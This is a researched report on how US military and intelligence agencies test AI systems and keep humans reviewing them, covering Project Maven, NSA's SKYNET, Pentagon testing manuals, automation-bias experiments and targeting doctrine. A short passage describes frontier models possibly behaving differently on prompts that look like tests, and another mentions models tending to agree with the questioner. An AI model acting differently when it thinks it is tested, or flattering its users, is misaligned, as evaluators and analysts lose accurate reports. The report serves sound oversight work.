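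The results are easy to misread because the targets are so rare. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the military and the Intelligence Community, told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that the objects NGA looks for fill about 0.02 per cent of the view from space. A face at an airport passport gate, he said, fills about 80 per cent of the camera's view.

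Suppose a detector searches a million tiles, 100 of which contain a launcher. Its recall is 90 per cent, and its false-alarm rate, the share of empty tiles it flags, is 1 per cent.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher in the tile | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No launcher | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The detector finds 90 of the 100 launchers, but only 90 of its 10,089 alerts are correct, a precision of about 0.9 per cent. An analyst would have to open about 112 alerts for each launcher found. Overall accuracy, the share of all tiles that the detector gets right, is 99 per cent, which is lower than the 99.99 per cent a detector would score if it never raised an alert.

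Testers can get a much higher figure by accident. Labelling a million tiles is expensive, so they might assemble 1,000 tiles with launchers and 1,000 without. The same detector would raise 900 true alerts and 10 false ones, for a precision of 99 per cent. If the tiles are realistic, recall and the false-alarm rate carry over to the field, but precision doesn't because it depends on how common launchers are.

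A precision of 0.9 per cent may still be useful. At 30 seconds a tile, an analyst would need about 8,300 hours to check all million tiles but only 84 hours to check the alerts. The same alerts would be worthless as a list of things to strike. Raising the threshold might cut recall to 70 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent, leaving 70 true alerts and about 100 false ones.

Performance can also change after approval, because the enemy buys new netting or the satellite gets a new camera. Engineers call this drift. An easy check is to watch how often the detector raises an alert, since a jump from 1 per cent of tiles to 3 per cent means that something has changed. But the alert rate barely changes when the detector misses more launchers. If recall fell from 90 per cent to 50, the number of alerts would fall only from 10,089 to 10,049. Analysts therefore have to label fresh tiles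 from time to time, and they have to take them from places where they already know launchers are parked, because 10,000 random tiles would contain only about one launcher.

### Maven's detectors in the field

Project Maven, which also covers drone footage, is the best-known case, but its published figures are patchy. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cited a report that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week after combat trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven, gave a much less favourable account of the early deployment in Somalia. Special operators at first found the software useless and disconnected it. During a later live raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.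 Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

These accounts may not conflict. A detector that finds 80 of the 100 people in some footage but also draws 100 boxes around rocks and goats has a recall of 80 per cent and a precision of 44 per cent. "Accuracy" could refer to either figure or to another measure, and the public reports don't define it.

By 2024, Maven had been compared with human analysts. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of reporting by Bloomberg, said that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The training images came disproportionately from deserts, and Maven's rate fell elsewhere. The figure for snow is harder to trace. *Project Maven how US AI system failed to change Ukrainian conflict* (2024), an article hostile to the programme, quotes Bloomberg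 as reporting that Maven's rate for tanks could drop to 30 per cent on a snowy day.

Manson has since confirmed the general problem, though not that number, in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Manson said that in the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images, pressed their contractors for better models and retrained overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and the models then began to find things. The classical procedure worked under pressure because users noticed the problem when the inputs changed, and engineers could collect examples of what the model was missing. The 2024 percentages are probably out of date, since engineers who can retrain a model overnight are unlikely to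 have left it unchanged for two years.

The human figure of 84 per cent may be the most useful number in this record, because without it nobody could tell whether 60 per cent reflected a poor detector or very difficult images.

A detector also needs retesting when it moves to a new camera. Manson described an attempt to adapt Maven's algorithms, built to find things like tanks in satellite images, to recognise Chinese destroyers from a drone. The adapted algorithms sometimes recognised the ships. People involved told Manson that commanders would accept more errors in a cleared stretch of ocean than in a city, so the same error rates could be acceptable for one use but not for another.

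### Seven phones and 55 million

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, once used machine learning on a much harder problem. NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a leaked set of slides from June 2012, includes the test results. Analysts wanted to find couriers for al-Qaeda's leadership in Pakistan by looking for phones that were used like those of known couriers. They had 80 measurements of calling and travel for each of about 55 million phones, and seven known couriers.

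Seven examples are too few to split into a training set and a test set. The analysts therefore held out one courier at a time, trained the model on the other six, and checked how highly it ranked the missing one among 100,000 randomly chosen phones. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier. They reported that a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had a false-alarm rate of 0.18 per cent at a threshold that missed half the couriers. When they added training examples by searching NSA reports for the word "courier", the rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

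The arithmetic used for the launchers also applies to those percentages. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) pointed out that 0.18 per cent of 55 million is about 99,000 people. The lower rate still gives 4,400 false alerts. The NSA did not know how many couriers Pakistan had, but if there were 1,000, a model that found half of them would produce 500 true alerts among 4,900, a precision of about 10 per cent. With 100 couriers, precision would be about 1 per cent.

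The recall figure is even weaker. If a model finds four couriers out of seven, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 18 to 90 per cent. The seven may also have worked the same routes, in which case finding one from the other six reveals little about how well the model would find couriers unconnected to them. An earlier, simpler version of the detector had looked promising, with miss and false alarm rates both between 10 and 20 per cent. It did much worse in a fairer test, when the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

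When the analysts ran the better model on all 55 million phones, 21 of the 500 highest scorers were already NSA targets, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The model had found a real signal, though some of it may be circular, because the extra training examples came from the NSA's own reporting. One of the top scorers was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whom the NSA labelled a member of al-Qaeda. Nextgov's simpler explanation for his score was that he often travelled to conflict areas to report. Whether the score counts as an error depends on the question being asked, since the model was used to find people who travel like couriers, and a journalist with good contacts may well do so.

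The public dispute began in 2016, when Ars Technica suggested that the system might have led to the deaths of innocent people and quoted Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic". SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people* also reported the views of Ball, who thought random forests were a good method but the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation inadequate. Jim Treinen, of the security company ProtectWise, was also worried about the small training set. But he expected that the software only advised human analysts, who made the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so".

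Ball was right about the validation. The accusation about deaths goes beyond the slides, where the analysts called their findings preliminary and reported no strike based on a score. Using a ranking with 1 per cent precision to choose whom to kill would be monstrous, though it could be a sensible way to choose whose records to read next.

### The Pentagon's manual and its exclusion

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, is the clearest official statement of how to test such models. It covers operational testing, in which independent testers try a system under real operating conditions, and it would have ruled out much of what went wrong with SKYNET.

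The manual separates four sets of data. Developers fit the model on a training set and tune it on a validation set. They share a test set with the testers, so that both sides measure the same thing. The testers also keep an independent test set, which developers never receive and which shares no examples with the other three. It has to represent real operations, include some faulty inputs, and contain examples unlike the training data, to show how the model performs when conditions change. It should also grow over time.

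Test plans have to include accuracy, precision and recall, along with measures suited to the mission. Testers examine the model as part of the whole system and check whether users can predict what it will do and notice when it goes wrong. After the system enters service, testers must be able to detect drift quickly. Programme managers have to decide in advance which changes will trigger a new test, and testers help provide ways to return to an earlier version if performance drops.

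This is a good procedure for a vehicle detector, but the manual's opening section excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". The Department of Defense said it would update the manual when test procedures for these types had matured. It described supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the most mature area. A year later the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to its entire workforce.

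The exclusion was honest, since officials could have stretched the manual to cover chatbots and let programme offices report meaningless figures for precision and recall. Two months after the manual came out, the Pentagon's office for developmental testing, which examines systems while engineers are still building them, published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The office's web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes the methods and tools as still emerging, and comprehensive testing as a challenge for many AI components.

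### NGA's accreditation of models

Accreditation is an official decision, based on evidence, that a model or system is fit for a stated purpose. On 3 September 2024, NGA launched a pilot, Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, for models that analyse imagery and other location data (NGA, 2024). The accreditors assess how a team develops and tests its model and how robust those procedures are, so the result is partly a judgement on the team.

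Whitworth's reason, reported in DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*, was that a mistaken identification could end with the United States apologising for its actions. According to the article, the pilot was to address generative AI as well as traditional computer vision, though Whitworth described it as more about visual models than language models.

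Whitworth (2025) did not announce the first two accreditations until a speech the following May, reported in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. One was for a model used in NGA's part of Maven and the other was for a model from another intelligence organisation. NGA had spent part of the time working out what belongs on a model card, a short document that records a model's intended use, test results and limits. Whitworth promised to keep the process swift, unlike the "onerous" security approval that government software normally needs.

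A year later, ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) described a "computer vision model accreditation campaign", in which NGA invites companies to submit models to a 90-day process. Accredited models count as vetted for operational use, which may help their makers win contracts. The campaign probably grew out of the pilot, although ISS Tracker doesn't link the two. Its name refers only to computer vision, and NGA has not announced an accredited language model.

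### Where the procedure fails for a frontier model

A test set works because it samples the inputs a model will receive in use. The tiles in the launcher example represent the images that a particular satellite will take of particular regions, and a tester can list the ways those images vary. The inputs to a general assistant are whatever its users type. Testers should sample last month's prompts, but users change what they ask as they learn what the model can do. A sample from GenAI.mil's first month would probably contain many emails and little intelligence analysis.

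Many requests also have more than one good answer. Two analysts' summaries of the same ten-page report may both be accurate and share hardly a sentence. Testers can still break such a task into countable parts. Suppose experts list 20 points that a summary should include. The model's summary makes 15 claims, of which the report supports 14, and covers 12 of the 20 points. The equivalents of precision and recall are then 93 per cent and 60 per cent. But experts will disagree about the 20 points, and a wrong date counts the same as a wrong country. Some questions that call for judgement, such as why a general has left the capital, may have no agreed answer for years.

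The wording of a question can also affect the answer. "Is the brigade preparing to move?" and "What shows that the brigade is preparing to move?" concern the same evidence, but the second assumes that the brigade is preparing to move. Manson told Bateman that models tend to agree with the questioner, a serious fault in a tool for people who are supposed to test their own assumptions. Even identical wording can produce different answers, because the software usually picks each next word partly at random. Testers therefore have to ask each question in several forms, repeat each form, and report how much the answers vary.

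A frontier model may also respond differently to a prompt that resembles a test than to real work, whereas a vehicle detector processes a test tile exactly as it processes any other. The frontier model's training text includes a great deal about how people test AI. A prompt can resemble a test if, for example, it contains an invented country and an obvious temptation to break a rule. If the model does respond differently to such prompts, a good score shows only how it behaves in tests. Building test prompts from real working files makes them look less like tests. Testers can also compare the failure rate in the test with the rate in a sample of live use, and treat a large gap as a warning.

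Another rule is that the independent test set must share nothing with the training data. Under the manual, testers should seek contractual access to the developer's training data and the model's parameters. The maker of a frontier model is unlikely to hand over either, and its training data may include most of the public internet. If testers ask such a model to assess the evidence available before a famous invasion, it may answer correctly because it was trained on histories of the invasion. Intelligence agencies have an unusual advantage because they hold large archives that have never been online. They lose this advantage if they run the test on a company's own servers and the company keeps the prompts.

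### What 300 clean answers prove

Suppose testers give an assistant 300 prompts about translating diplomatic cables, and experts find no serious error in the answers. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 answers would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent. The testers can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. The upper limit after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3 divided by *n*, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 answers without a failure. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

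A failure rate of 1 per cent would mean many failures on a large platform. If half a million people each sent one prompt a day, there would be 5,000 failures daily.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers wrote 30 questions and reworded each one ten times, a model that can handle a question in one form can probably handle it in most of the others. In the worst case, the 300 trials give no more information than 30 would, and the upper limit is nearly 10 per cent.

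More importantly, the limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. Three hundred error-free translations don't show how reliably the model would rank suspects. The limit may not even hold for cables in a rarer language, or for cables in which an adversary has planted text to mislead the model. A set of test tiles can represent the launcher detector's whole job, but no list of 300 prompts could represent everything a general assistant might be asked to do. Adding more prompts of the same kind reduces uncertainty only about the tasks already tested.

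### Test sets, blind grading and retests

Much of the old procedure still works if testers apply it to one task at a time. An office that wants to use a frontier model to search intercepted messages for signs of a missile test can have it answer yes or no for each message, label a few thousand old messages, and draw up the same error table as for the launchers. The base-rate problem remains. If 100 messages in a million matter, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate will produce about 10,000 false alarms.

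For longer answers, the best substitute for a label is a grade from an expert who doesn't know whether the model or an analyst wrote the answer. Testers would take 200 real requests, collect an answer to each from the model and from an analyst, remove anything that reveals the author, and have two experts grade every answer separately. The blinding matters because some graders distrust anything from a machine and others are too impressed by fluent prose. How often the two experts agree shows how reliable the grades are. The analysts' error rate is the baseline, as it was for Maven.

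Such comparisons need more answers than people tend to expect. If analysts make serious errors in 5 per cent of their 200 answers and the model in 8 per cent of its 200, the three-point gap has a margin of error of nearly five points, so the testers can't tell which is better. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 1,200 answers from the analysts and as many from the model.

The rule of retesting after every change also still applies, but far more things count as a change. A detector changes when engineers retrain it, while an assistant can change when the company supplies a new model version, an administrator edits the standing instructions, or someone connects a new database. Testers need to test the model, instructions and databases together, and record which combination produced which answers.

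Expert grading is manageable for a single task. If two experts each spend 20 minutes on each of 300 answers, a round of grading takes 200 hours. An office that used models from three companies, each updated every two months, would need 18 rounds a year, or 3,600 hours, which is about two full-time experts. That is a small commitment for a task such as warning of a missile launch. An agency could not do the same for everything its staff do with an assistant, so it would have to choose the tasks where a mistake would do the most harm and rely on ordinary caution for the rest. The White House has asked for both rigorous testing and speed, which makes this choice more pressing. A 90-day accreditation, like the one NGA offers for vision models, could easily end after the company had replaced the model.

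### What the agencies have published about language models

Official figures on language software mostly concern speed. In the 2025 speech, Whitworth said that a system that tracks changes in harbours by reading port websites, shipping notices and imagery had cut data preparation time by 90 per cent. Another system, which helps NGA's maritime safety office sort 1,100 messages a day, cut processing time by about 65 per cent and data-entry errors by 35 per cent compared with manual methods. Whitworth did not explain how NGA counted those errors, or whether the software made new kinds of error that a count of data-entry errors would miss. Neither system is necessarily a frontier model.

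The Pentagon likewise stressed how much time GenAI.mil saved on the report to Congress, but it did not publish a blind comparison of that report with an older one.

Some tests come closer to frontier models. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that NGA was running at least three tests of multimodal models, which work with images and text together, so that an analyst could discuss a picture with the model. Whitworth said the models would improve the speed and completeness of identification but gave no scores. NGA had also begun to train leading commercial models on its own past reports. This may well make the models more useful to analysts, but it also means testers can no longer use those reports as unseen examples.

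Manson said that the United States was beginning to try out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on military planning questions such as whether a plan will succeed. Manson added that several studies have found that models lean towards escalation, and that officers did not seem to be relying heavily on the answers. Planning is especially hard to test because nobody can observe how the rejected plan would have turned out, and a model's escalation in a war game may reflect how the designers wrote the scenario. Testers can measure narrower things, such as whether the model's recommendation changes when they swap the names of the two countries.

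The standard test methods that the White House ordered in NSPM-11 could eventually fill some of these gaps. The Pentagon, acting through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence have to write these methods, which must also cover how agencies keep high-security systems fit for use after deployment. The planned test range depends on funding. It is unclear whether officials have finished the methods or begun work on the range.

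The memorandum's definitions of reliability and robustness are hard to apply to a general assistant. Reliability is the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". An official can specify each part of that definition with a number or a list for the launcher detector, but someone would first have to decide what a general assistant is required to do. Robustness includes performance "outside intended operating conditions", and few conditions fall outside those intended for an assistant approved for general analytical work.

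A shared range could help most by storing test sets. Each of the 18 intelligence organisations now has reason to build its own collection of labelled messages, graded summaries and old cases with known outcomes, but few can spare the experts to do it. A central collection, used only on government machines, would let them test a new model on hundreds of real tasks within days of its arrival. The staff who maintain it would have to replace the questions regularly, because engineers who see the results will start adjusting their prompts to raise their scores.

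## Does human review still work when the output is an argument or a plan?

An agency that can test only a few of a model's tasks has to rely on its staff to catch mistakes in the rest. Human review means a person checks an AI output, and can reject it, before anyone relies or acts on it. Nearly all the older rules include some version of this, but they require less than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests.

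### What the rules ask of the reviewer

The best-known rule, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the armed forces to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase occurs five times, but the glossary does not define it, though it does define "failure", "operator" and "operating state". The words "in the loop" do not appear in the policy, the review procedures or the glossary.

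A Pentagon official told NOTUS in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is hard to reconcile with the autonomous weapons that the directive allows, because the only human judgment involved may be deciding when and where to switch one on. Tan also reads the directive's standard for human judgment as requiring less than constant control. US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives the review because of urgent military need.

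The official may still have described current practice correctly. Tan gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack.

The directive's restriction to weapons matters more for frontier models. A model that drafts a strike plan for a staff officer appears to fall outside the directive, even if the officer follows the plan exactly. Tan considers it unclear which of the Pentagon's categories planning agents belong in.

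The intelligence rules apply more directly to written analysis. Under the U.S. Intelligence Community's 2020 framework, the assessed risk determined where and how closely a person should be involved. Staff were to ask whether that person should step in before analysts use the results or only before the results go to others. They were also to ask who is accountable, whether that person knows it, and what he or she needs to know about the AI to judge its reliability. The framework also raised the question of whether adding an accountable human might introduce new biases.

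Under ODNI's Directive 505, staff remain responsible for any analysis or decision that draws on AI, and they must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" its findings when appropriate. To reject a finding for good reason, an analyst needs time, access to the evidence and enough knowledge of the subject to see what is wrong. ODNI set no minimum for any of these, and the directive contains no general duty to check every output.

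### Thirty seconds or five hours

These rules work well for a detector. The analyst looks at the same image the model was given and only has to decide whether the box contains a launcher, which they can do without the model's help. At 30 seconds per alert, one person can review 600 alerts in five hours.

Even this review has a gap, because an analyst who checks every alert perfectly will still not find the launchers that the detector missed.

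Suppose a frontier model reads 400 intelligence reports and writes a 20-page assessment of whether a neighbouring state is preparing to invade. The assessment contains 60 factual claims. To check one, the analyst has to find the report behind it and compare the claim with the relevant passage. At five minutes a claim, checking all 60 takes five hours. The check is worth doing even if the model is quite accurate. If each claim had a 98 per cent chance of being right, and the errors were independent, only about 30 per cent of such assessments would be free of factual mistakes.

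Five hours of checking may be acceptable if an analyst would have needed a week to write the assessment, because the agency still saves most of the week. But agencies often adopt these models for speed, and a manager who expects the assessment within a few hours has not allowed time for the check.

Checking facts also doesn't test the argument. All 60 claims could be true and the conclusion still wrong, for example because the model treated a routine annual exercise as preparation for war. The model may also have left out the three reports that supported a different conclusion. To notice the omission, the analyst would have to search the other material, which is much of the work the model was supposed to save.

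Supervisors rely on human analysts to have read the sources and to be able to answer questions about them, and have never checked every claim in a draft. The 2020 framework asks how staff would answer a reader who said, "How do you know this?" An analyst who has read only the model's assessment can't answer that properly, and any answer from the model would also need checking.

Plans are even harder to review because they concern things that have not happened yet. A logistics officer can confirm that a bridge on the proposed route exists and look up its load limit, but can't verify whether the enemy will destroy it. The officer may also see only the three options the model listed, even if a fourth would be better.

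Approval can also go out of date. Tan describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, which a reconnaissance flight spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The commander reviewed the plan, but the situation it was based on no longer exists.

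### Experiments with aircraft pictures

People who review automated advice can rely on it more than its accuracy justifies (automation bias) or reject it when it deserves trust (algorithm aversion). Both mistakes have contributed to deaths in war. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, also blame an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

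In the earlier study, Horowitz (the former Pentagon official) and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with partly obscured pictures and had either 10 or 7 seconds for each.

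In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right. Participants could keep their first answer or change it.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. That figure alone doesn't measure over-reliance, since changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible. Reliance also varied with people's background in AI, measured by their knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background were slightly averse to the AI's advice, those with a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore leave staff more inclined to over-rely on AI than no course, although the study compared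 people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who can barely do a task has little reason to overrule an adviser, so the results may not apply to experienced analysts.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

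| Result in the easier rounds with AI advice | West Point cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |

The percentages for wrong advice understate how often people followed it, because they are shares of all the rounds, including those in which the AI was right. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent. The adjustment included practice scores, so the cadets' greater skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Their training might, but the experiment did not test it separately.

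The figures for rejecting correct advice probably exaggerate distrust. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, the expected number of rounds is about 524, close to the 516 counted. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received correct advice and changed nothing would then count as having rejected it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the system.

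Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the label made almost no difference to the civilians. Honest test results may therefore help trained reviewers decide how much to trust a model, but a vague assurance that it has been "extensively tested" could mislead them.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a 20-page assessment. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which gave them a view to defend, whereas a person who asks a chatbot for an assessment usually reads the model's conclusion first. Everything needed to check the easier pictures was on the screen, but the evidence for an assessment is spread over hundreds of reports. Both differences suggest that over-reliance would be worse with text. But an analyst has more than ten seconds, knows the subject and has a professional reputation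 to protect.

Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. But the results concern aircraft recognition and do not show how many errors an intelligence analyst would catch in an assessment written by a frontier model.

Human reviewers may not get better as models improve. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people over-relied more on an aid that was consistently accurate than on one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a model improves from 5 wrong claims in 100 to 1 in 200, and its reviewers, who now seldom find errors, go from catching 80 per cent of them to catching 20 per cent. The share of wrong claims that get through falls from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The assessments have improved, but the reviewers contribute very little, and they may not be ready when the model is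 used on a subject it handles badly.

### Can agencies redesign the review?

The case for keeping human review is that nobody has to check all 60 claims in every assessment. An agency can sample the claims, have the model link each one to its source, add a second reviewer, and check every claim only in the most important assessments.

The effects of sampling and links are easy to calculate. Suppose three of the 60 claims are wrong, links cut the time to check each claim from five minutes to one, and the reviewer recognises every error among the claims they check.

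| Claims checked at random | Time without links | Time with links | Chance of finding at least one error | Chance of finding the most serious error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 minutes | 10 minutes | 43% | 17% |
| 32 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 32 minutes | 90% | 53% |
| 60 | 5 hours | 1 hour | 100% | 100% |

Checking a small sample of claims is a good way to monitor the model but a poor way to clear a single assessment, especially if one error would overturn the conclusion. If reviewers check ten claims from each of 30 assessments and find that 15 of the 300 are wrong, the error rate is about 5 per cent, give or take 2.5 points. That margin is somewhat wider if the errors cluster in a few assessments. The head of an office could set a limit in advance and stop using the model for that task if the error rate exceeds it.

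Links to sources save reviewers the most time and let them quickly spot a source that doesn't support the claim. But links don't show which reports the model left out, and the linked material may be out of date. NOTUS reported that outdated data had apparently contributed to a mistaken US strike on a girls' school in Iran.

A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers work separately. If each catches 70 per cent of errors independently, together they catch 91 per cent. If the second reviewer sees the first one's signature and skims, the total stays close to 70 per cent. A second model could review the output in minutes, but models trained on much the same text may share blind spots.

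Kahn and colleagues, citing Romeo and Conti, report that the best way to reduce automation bias is to get people to engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. Of these measures, the research therefore favours links that an analyst actually opens over a paragraph in which the model explains its own reasoning. But neither aircraft experiment compared methods of review, so the benefit for long assessments is an educated guess.

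Agencies could test this with a small experiment. They could plant five errors in each of several model-written assessments, such as two false facts, two conclusions that don't follow and one missing report. Forty analysts would each review one assessment, some with links, some with a partner and some after writing down their own view first. At five hours each, the reviews would take 200 hours of staff time. The agency would learn which errors reviewers catch with each method, and how often they object to something that was correct. With forty analysts, the experiment would reveal only large differences, such as reviewers using one method missing nearly every omission.

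The same test would show whether staff use their right to reject AI findings in daily work. If they accept 1,000 recommendations in a row, the model may be excellent or they may have stopped reading, and a supervisor could plant a few errors to find out which. Managers also have to make it practical for analysts to reject findings, because an analyst who rejects one may have to justify a late report, while one who accepts it usually has nothing to explain.

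Matching the review to the stakes is the most practical of these ideas, and the 2020 framework already reflects it. An office that produces 20 assessments a week would need 100 hours to check them all without links, but only 10 to check the two that will inform a serious decision. However, the office has to know in advance which two those are, and a background note can become important months later.

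### From starting each step to supervising it

The US military is moving towards requiring human action less often. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint doctrine for choosing and attacking targets, but it has not published the text. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises a June report by Bloomberg, whose journalists had seen internal documents. Under the existing procedures, a human operator starts every action. The new doctrine describes possible systems in which AI starts some steps while a person supervises.

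Officials played down the change. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Bloomberg that the revision had been in progress for several years and drew on lessons from military operations. A defence official said that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) lists an update of its own targeting publication to match the joint one, which is some official evidence that the doctrine has changed.

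When a person has to start each step, a tired or busy reviewer causes delay. With the change, the software starts the step and the supervisor has to notice a problem and intervene, so inattention may let a mistake through. Bloomberg's account, as Amoussou relays it, does not specify which steps AI could start, or whether a step goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing. The experiments also did not measure whether people fail to act without a prompt.

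Speed makes the supervisor's job harder. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, as promising that humans will "always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the same statement, Cooper said that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. The paper also notes that an Army unit using Maven did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. For the same number of targets, this leaves about a hundredth of the staff time per target. Much of the lost time was probably clerical work, such as copying coordinates between systems, but some of those 2,000 people would also have noticed mistakes.

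Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on a tool that would also speed up the choice of targets. At a September hearing in Washington, critics warned that AI targeting might outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The law does little to prevent this. CNN reported that it makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions and their consequences but places no explicit limit on where in the targeting process they may use AI. Commanders are therefore fully accountable for a plan they approve, however little time they had to review it.

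### The pending revision and the Senate's proposals

The update of the weapons directive was due in September but has still not been published. More updates will follow. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the Pentagon must also review the directive every year to keep up with AI. Meanwhile, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had set a timetable for the new command that will use autonomous weapons.

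Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine veteran, objected to the 90-day deadline a week after the White House set it. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on US troops, allies or civilians. Allied governments might then close their bases and airspace to US forces, and that prospect would give adversaries a reason to trick hastily fielded weapons into such an attack. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, and later that month told NOTUS that Hegseth's office had not replied.

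Two of Gallego's six questions went beyond weapons to software that recommends targets. This is the larger gap, because even a much stricter directive would not cover an AI-written target list unless the Pentagon also extended the directive's scope.

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting some of the directive into law. Its draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June, keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds requirements for weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that people would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures and near misses. The draft forbids using AI for any decision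 to launch a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets.

These requirements cover the equipment more than the operator's task. They would give an operator a way to stop a weapon, but not necessarily enough time or information to know when to stop it. The committee also assigned much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

Horowitz told NOTUS that the pending update was less of a concern, because the military wants reliable weapons, but that Congress could usefully write the central role of human judgment into law. The committee's draft would partly do this. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which would extend the standard from weapons to plans. The draft does not explain what the phrase means for a plan. Congress could require commanders to record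 what evidence the reviewer saw, how long the review took and whether the reviewer changed anything. These requirements would work equally well for a plan based on a detector's alerts and for one produced by a frontier model.

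## What happened when a frontier model was added to Project Maven?

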